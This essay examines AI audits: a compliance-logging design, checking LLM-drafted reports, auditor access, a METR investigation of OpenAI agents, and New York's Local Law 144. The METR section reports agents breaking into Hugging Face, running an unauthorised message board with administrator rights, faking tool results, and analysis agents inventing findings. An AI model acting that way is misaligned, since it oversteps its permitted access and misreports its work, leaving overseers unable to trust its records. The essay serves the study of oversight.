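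To test the design, Goncalves and Correia generated 10,000 artificial records of network traffic, about 20% of them attacks, and trained a model to recognise the attacks. They compared their system with ordinary software that logged only the settings, the performance figures and the model. Among other things, they checked whether each run had the required files, whether the files referred to one another, and how many steps an auditor needed to retrieve them.

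The comparison mostly shows that the system produces the files it was designed to produce. The required files include the manifest, the compliance log and the dossier, which the ordinary software was not instructed to create. Legal coverage has a similar weakness, because the system calculates it from its own table of duties. If a lender listed 20 duties and had evidence for 18, its coverage would be 90%. Deleting the two duties without evidence would raise it to 100%.

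The system stores two figures on explanation quality, which show whether a repeated run ranks the features in a similar order and whether a few features account for most of the result, but neither measures faithfulness. The operator holds both the files and the manifest, so it could change them together. Goncalves and Correia mention storing data in an outside ledger as an option. The completeness check covers single runs, so it wouldn't detect a run that nobody logged.

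The article has errors that a careful reader should notice. Its conclusion states that it includes no evaluation with real or synthetic data, but an earlier section reports one. It also claims that Article 96 of the AI Act requires operators to keep compliance files continuously retrievable, but Article 96 is about guidelines the Commission has to write. If a lender copied that citation into its table, the row would look as authoritative as the others.

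The design is still useful in practice because it uses common, free software and lets an auditor find everything about a run from one identifier. Each version of the legal table has an owner and an approver, and the system records which version applied to each run, so the regulator can see what the operator believed its duties were at the time. Goncalves and Correia acknowledge that no auditors or data protection officers took part in the evaluation, so it remains unknown whether the system makes real audits better or faster.

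### Reports drafted by a language model

A lender could give its March log to a language model and ask for a compliance report. The model might write, "All 1,200 refusals followed policy version 7, and a loan officer reviewed every borderline case, reflecting our commitment to responsible lending." The regulator can check against the log whether the refusals followed version 7. Whether an officer reviewed every borderline case depends on what "borderline" means, and no record could prove or disprove that the reviews reflect a commitment to responsible lending.

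Before anyone can check the draft, the lender has to add several things:

- For each factual statement, it should supply the database query that selects the relevant records, and the root hash of the log it searched.
- Ordinary software should calculate the figures, so that the regulator can rerun the query and get the same number.
- Words such as "borderline" need a definition, for instance a score between 600 and 640.
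- A named employee should compare each sentence with the result of its query and sign the final text.

Citing real records is not enough, because they may not support the sentence. The model could cite 80 genuine entries for its claim about borderline cases even if the reviewer field is empty in all of them.

These steps also don't show what the model left out. If the log showed that 30 applicants had complained and the draft didn't mention it, every sentence in the draft could still be true. The regulator can reduce this risk by setting questions in advance, including how many application numbers have no decision, and requiring an answer to each.

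*We will not regulate AI effectively by asking for nicer narratives*, from Pascal's Chatbot Q&As, is a commentary by ChatGPT-5.2 on Goncalves and Correia's preprint. It correctly states that the preprint contains no empirical results. It then predicts, without citing any support, that if developers ignore the advice, "public trust collapses faster than performance improves". The two statements sound equally confident, but a reader can check only the first against the preprint.

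### Who selects, who pays and who gets access

The calculation for the 300 records assumes that the regulator picked them. If the lender picked them and 100 of the 1,200 refusals were faulty, it could fill the sample from the 1,100 clean records. The lender should also seal the log before the regulator draws the sample, because otherwise it could correct the chosen records before sealing the log.

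If the lender hires the auditor and can hire another one next year, the auditor has a financial reason to avoid conflict, even if nobody asks for a favour. A regulator could instead appoint the auditor and charge the lender for the work, which would at least stop the lender from choosing a lenient one.

Auditors also depend on the operator for access. In *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) argue that auditors who can only send inputs to a model and read its outputs will miss serious problems. They call for access to the model's internals and to information about how the company built and deployed it. For the lender's model, the difference would be roughly this:

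| Access | What the regulator can do | What may stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Queries | Change an applicant's gender or income and compare the decisions | Behaviour that appears only for inputs nobody tries |
| Weights | Search the model systematically for such inputs, and compare its hash with the published commitment | What the developers intended and knew |
| Internal documents, data and staff | Read the lender's own test results and ask who approved the model | Documents that the lender does not mention |

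Companies object that wider access could expose trade secrets. Casper and colleagues suggest that auditors could examine a model in a secure environment under the company's control, without taking it away.

### METR's investigation at OpenAI

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI let three outside researchers work on its premises to examine the agents' behaviour. Two worked for METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, and one for Redwood Research. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), describes in detail where the records came from and how far the researchers could check them.

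OpenAI agreed to seven questions, one of which it had added, and set the period under investigation as 26 June to 13 July. The researchers spent six days at OpenAI over three visits and spoke with nine of its researchers in some depth. They couldn't access OpenAI's infrastructure directly or run the model behind about 95% of the agents involved, which OpenAI said it had deactivated.

| Record | Source | METR's check | What METR could not establish |
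|---|---|---|---|
| More than 70,000 messages and files from the agents' unauthorised message board | OpenAI, which copied the board on 20 July | Looked for successful deletions in the transcripts and found none | That no agent had altered the board, since agents had administrator rights to the system by 19 July |
| About 1,300 transcripts of agents' actions and reasoning | OpenAI, which selected them by keyword searches | Traced 100 random messages back to the transcripts | What was in the missing parts of many transcripts |
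| The assurance that the transcripts were unredacted | OpenAI | Noticed no sign of redaction | Whether the assurance was true |

The second check is a form of reconciliation. METR concluded from it that the agents in its dataset were responsible for well over 95% of the relevant messages, and that the dataset captured a bit over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. A sample of 100 can't support a much stronger claim, because even a perfect result would leave a possible gap of about 3%. Both lists came from OpenAI, so comparing them could not reveal anything missing from both.

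METR estimates that agents deliberately faked tool results in more than 7% of the transcripts. All the cases it found were small and obvious experiments. It found no agent that had successfully rewritten a transcript afterwards, but couldn't rule this out.

The first set contained only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had found by searching for signs of the intrusion. After METR pointed out that the data were incomplete, OpenAI invited the researchers back and supplied a much broader set. An auditor who states what is missing can therefore improve the evidence, at least when the company cooperates.

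Three people had far too much text to read, so they had AI agents analyse it. These agents overlooked a large amount of data for an early version of a chart, and one invented differences between two datasets. They also wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, much of it hard to check. The agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, as did about 5% of the agents under investigation, and METR could not rule out that the model had lied. A lender would have a similar problem if it used the same model to make loan decisions and to draft the compliance report about them.

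METR took no payment, but it accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth an estimated 400,000 dollars. It used them for the analysis, so this is not comparable to a fee. METR describes a subtler pressure in a footnote. It knew that its report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in future, and this affected its judgement calls on drafting and redactions, though it stands by its conclusions. OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report, and it limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to thirty. METR states that the report notes every other redaction that was important to the conclusions.

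The investigation did not cover OpenAI's safeguards, the extent of the security breach or the company's plans to prevent another one. Greenblatt (2026), the Redwood member, lists these exclusions in their own summary, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, but still calls the investigation an excellent precedent. A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the post accused OpenAI of imposing extremely restrictive terms and then taking credit for an independent investigation. The commenter wanted investigators to have full editorial independence and access like that of the US agency that investigates plane crashes.

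Outsiders learned a great deal that OpenAI could have kept to itself, but only about the questions and dates it had agreed to. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR had already asked AI companies to log such incidents systematically and to have independent researchers either investigate the most serious ones or review the findings. A company can decline to do this as long as it is voluntary.

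### Local Law 144 in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 is one of the first laws in the world to require an independent audit of algorithms for bias, according to Data & Society's *Response to New York City Department of Consumer and Worker Protection*. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)* page, employers may not use an automated tool for hiring or promotion decisions unless it has had a bias audit within the past year. They must publish information about the audit and notify candidates or employees. The department has enforced the law since 5 July 2023.

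The audits compare how often a tool selects people from different groups. The impact ratio is a group's selection rate divided by the highest rate of any group. If a tool selected 30% of men and 27% of women, the ratio for women would be 0.9. A ratio below 0.8 is a common warning sign in US discrimination cases.

In *Null Compliance*, Wright, Muenster and colleagues (2024) had 155 students look for the required documents from 391 employers. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13, both less than 5%. The other employers didn't necessarily break the law, because some may not have used a tool it covers. Employers also have considerable freedom to decide whether the law covers their software. An outsider who finds no audit therefore can't tell whether the employer is violating the law or exempt from it. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance".

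The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, later examined how the city had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025 (DCI Consulting, *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*). The Comptroller's staff reviewed 32 companies and found 17 instances of potential non-compliance, while the department had found one (RiskTemplate, *NYC Local Law 144 Explained*, 2026). The Comptroller called the enforcement "ineffective" and criticised both the handling of complaints and the accuracy of the compliance reviews (DLA Piper, *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers*, 2026).

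According to the Comptroller's summary, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), the department had particular trouble identifying violations by employers that disclosed no AI use or posted no audit. This is the same problem as the 50 missing refusals, but across a whole city. A department that starts from published audits will mostly find employers that have at least tried to comply. To find the others, it would need a separate list, such as the customers of companies that sell hiring software.

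DCI Consulting reports that the department has agreed to adopt most of the Comptroller's recommendations. But the city has a similar gap in its own offices. A state audit in 2026 found that the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use, according to City & State (2026). A city spokesperson replied that the latest annual report documented a record number of tools, but no one can tell from that number how many the agencies left out.

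### Do audits give false assurance?

Critics argue that a weak audit can be worse than none, because it gives people a reason to stop asking questions. Local Law 144 provides some support for this. Nearly all the audits that Wright and colleagues found reported impact ratios above 0.8. The tools may be fair, but employers with bad results could also have decided that the law didn't apply to them and posted nothing. Suppose 100 employers audit their tools, 40 get a ratio below 0.8, and only the other 60 publish. Job seekers would then see only good results.

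A narrow audit can also sound broader than it is. An impact ratio of 0.9 means that a tool selects two groups at similar rates, but the tool could still give applicants the wrong reason for a rejection. A lender could truthfully advertise an "independently audited" credit model even if the auditor checked only whether each record had a reason code.

But the evidence that enforcement in New York was weak also came from an audit. The department and the Comptroller reviewed the same law's requirements, and the department made one finding while the Comptroller made 17. Without that check on the department's work, the city would probably know much less about the problem. At OpenAI, the researchers obtained more complete data because they had reported what was missing. Even a poor compliance report can help a regulator, since it commits the operator to statements that others can later disprove.

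The charge that audits give false assurance is strongest when the audited company decides whether the public sees the result. Publishing every audit, good or bad, would remove much of that control, provided the law also makes clear which tools need an audit. The auditor should state who chose the records, which questions were out of scope and how many decisions had no record. Without that last number, a reader can't tell whether a fault rate below 1% applies to all of a lender's decisions or only the ones it logged.

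Illinois relies less on audits. According to the Washington Legal Foundation (2026), amendments in force since 1 January 2026 require employers to give notice of AI use and prohibit them from using it in a discriminatory way. An employer can't avoid the prohibition by declining to publish an audit, but a rejected candidate would still need evidence that the tool discriminated.
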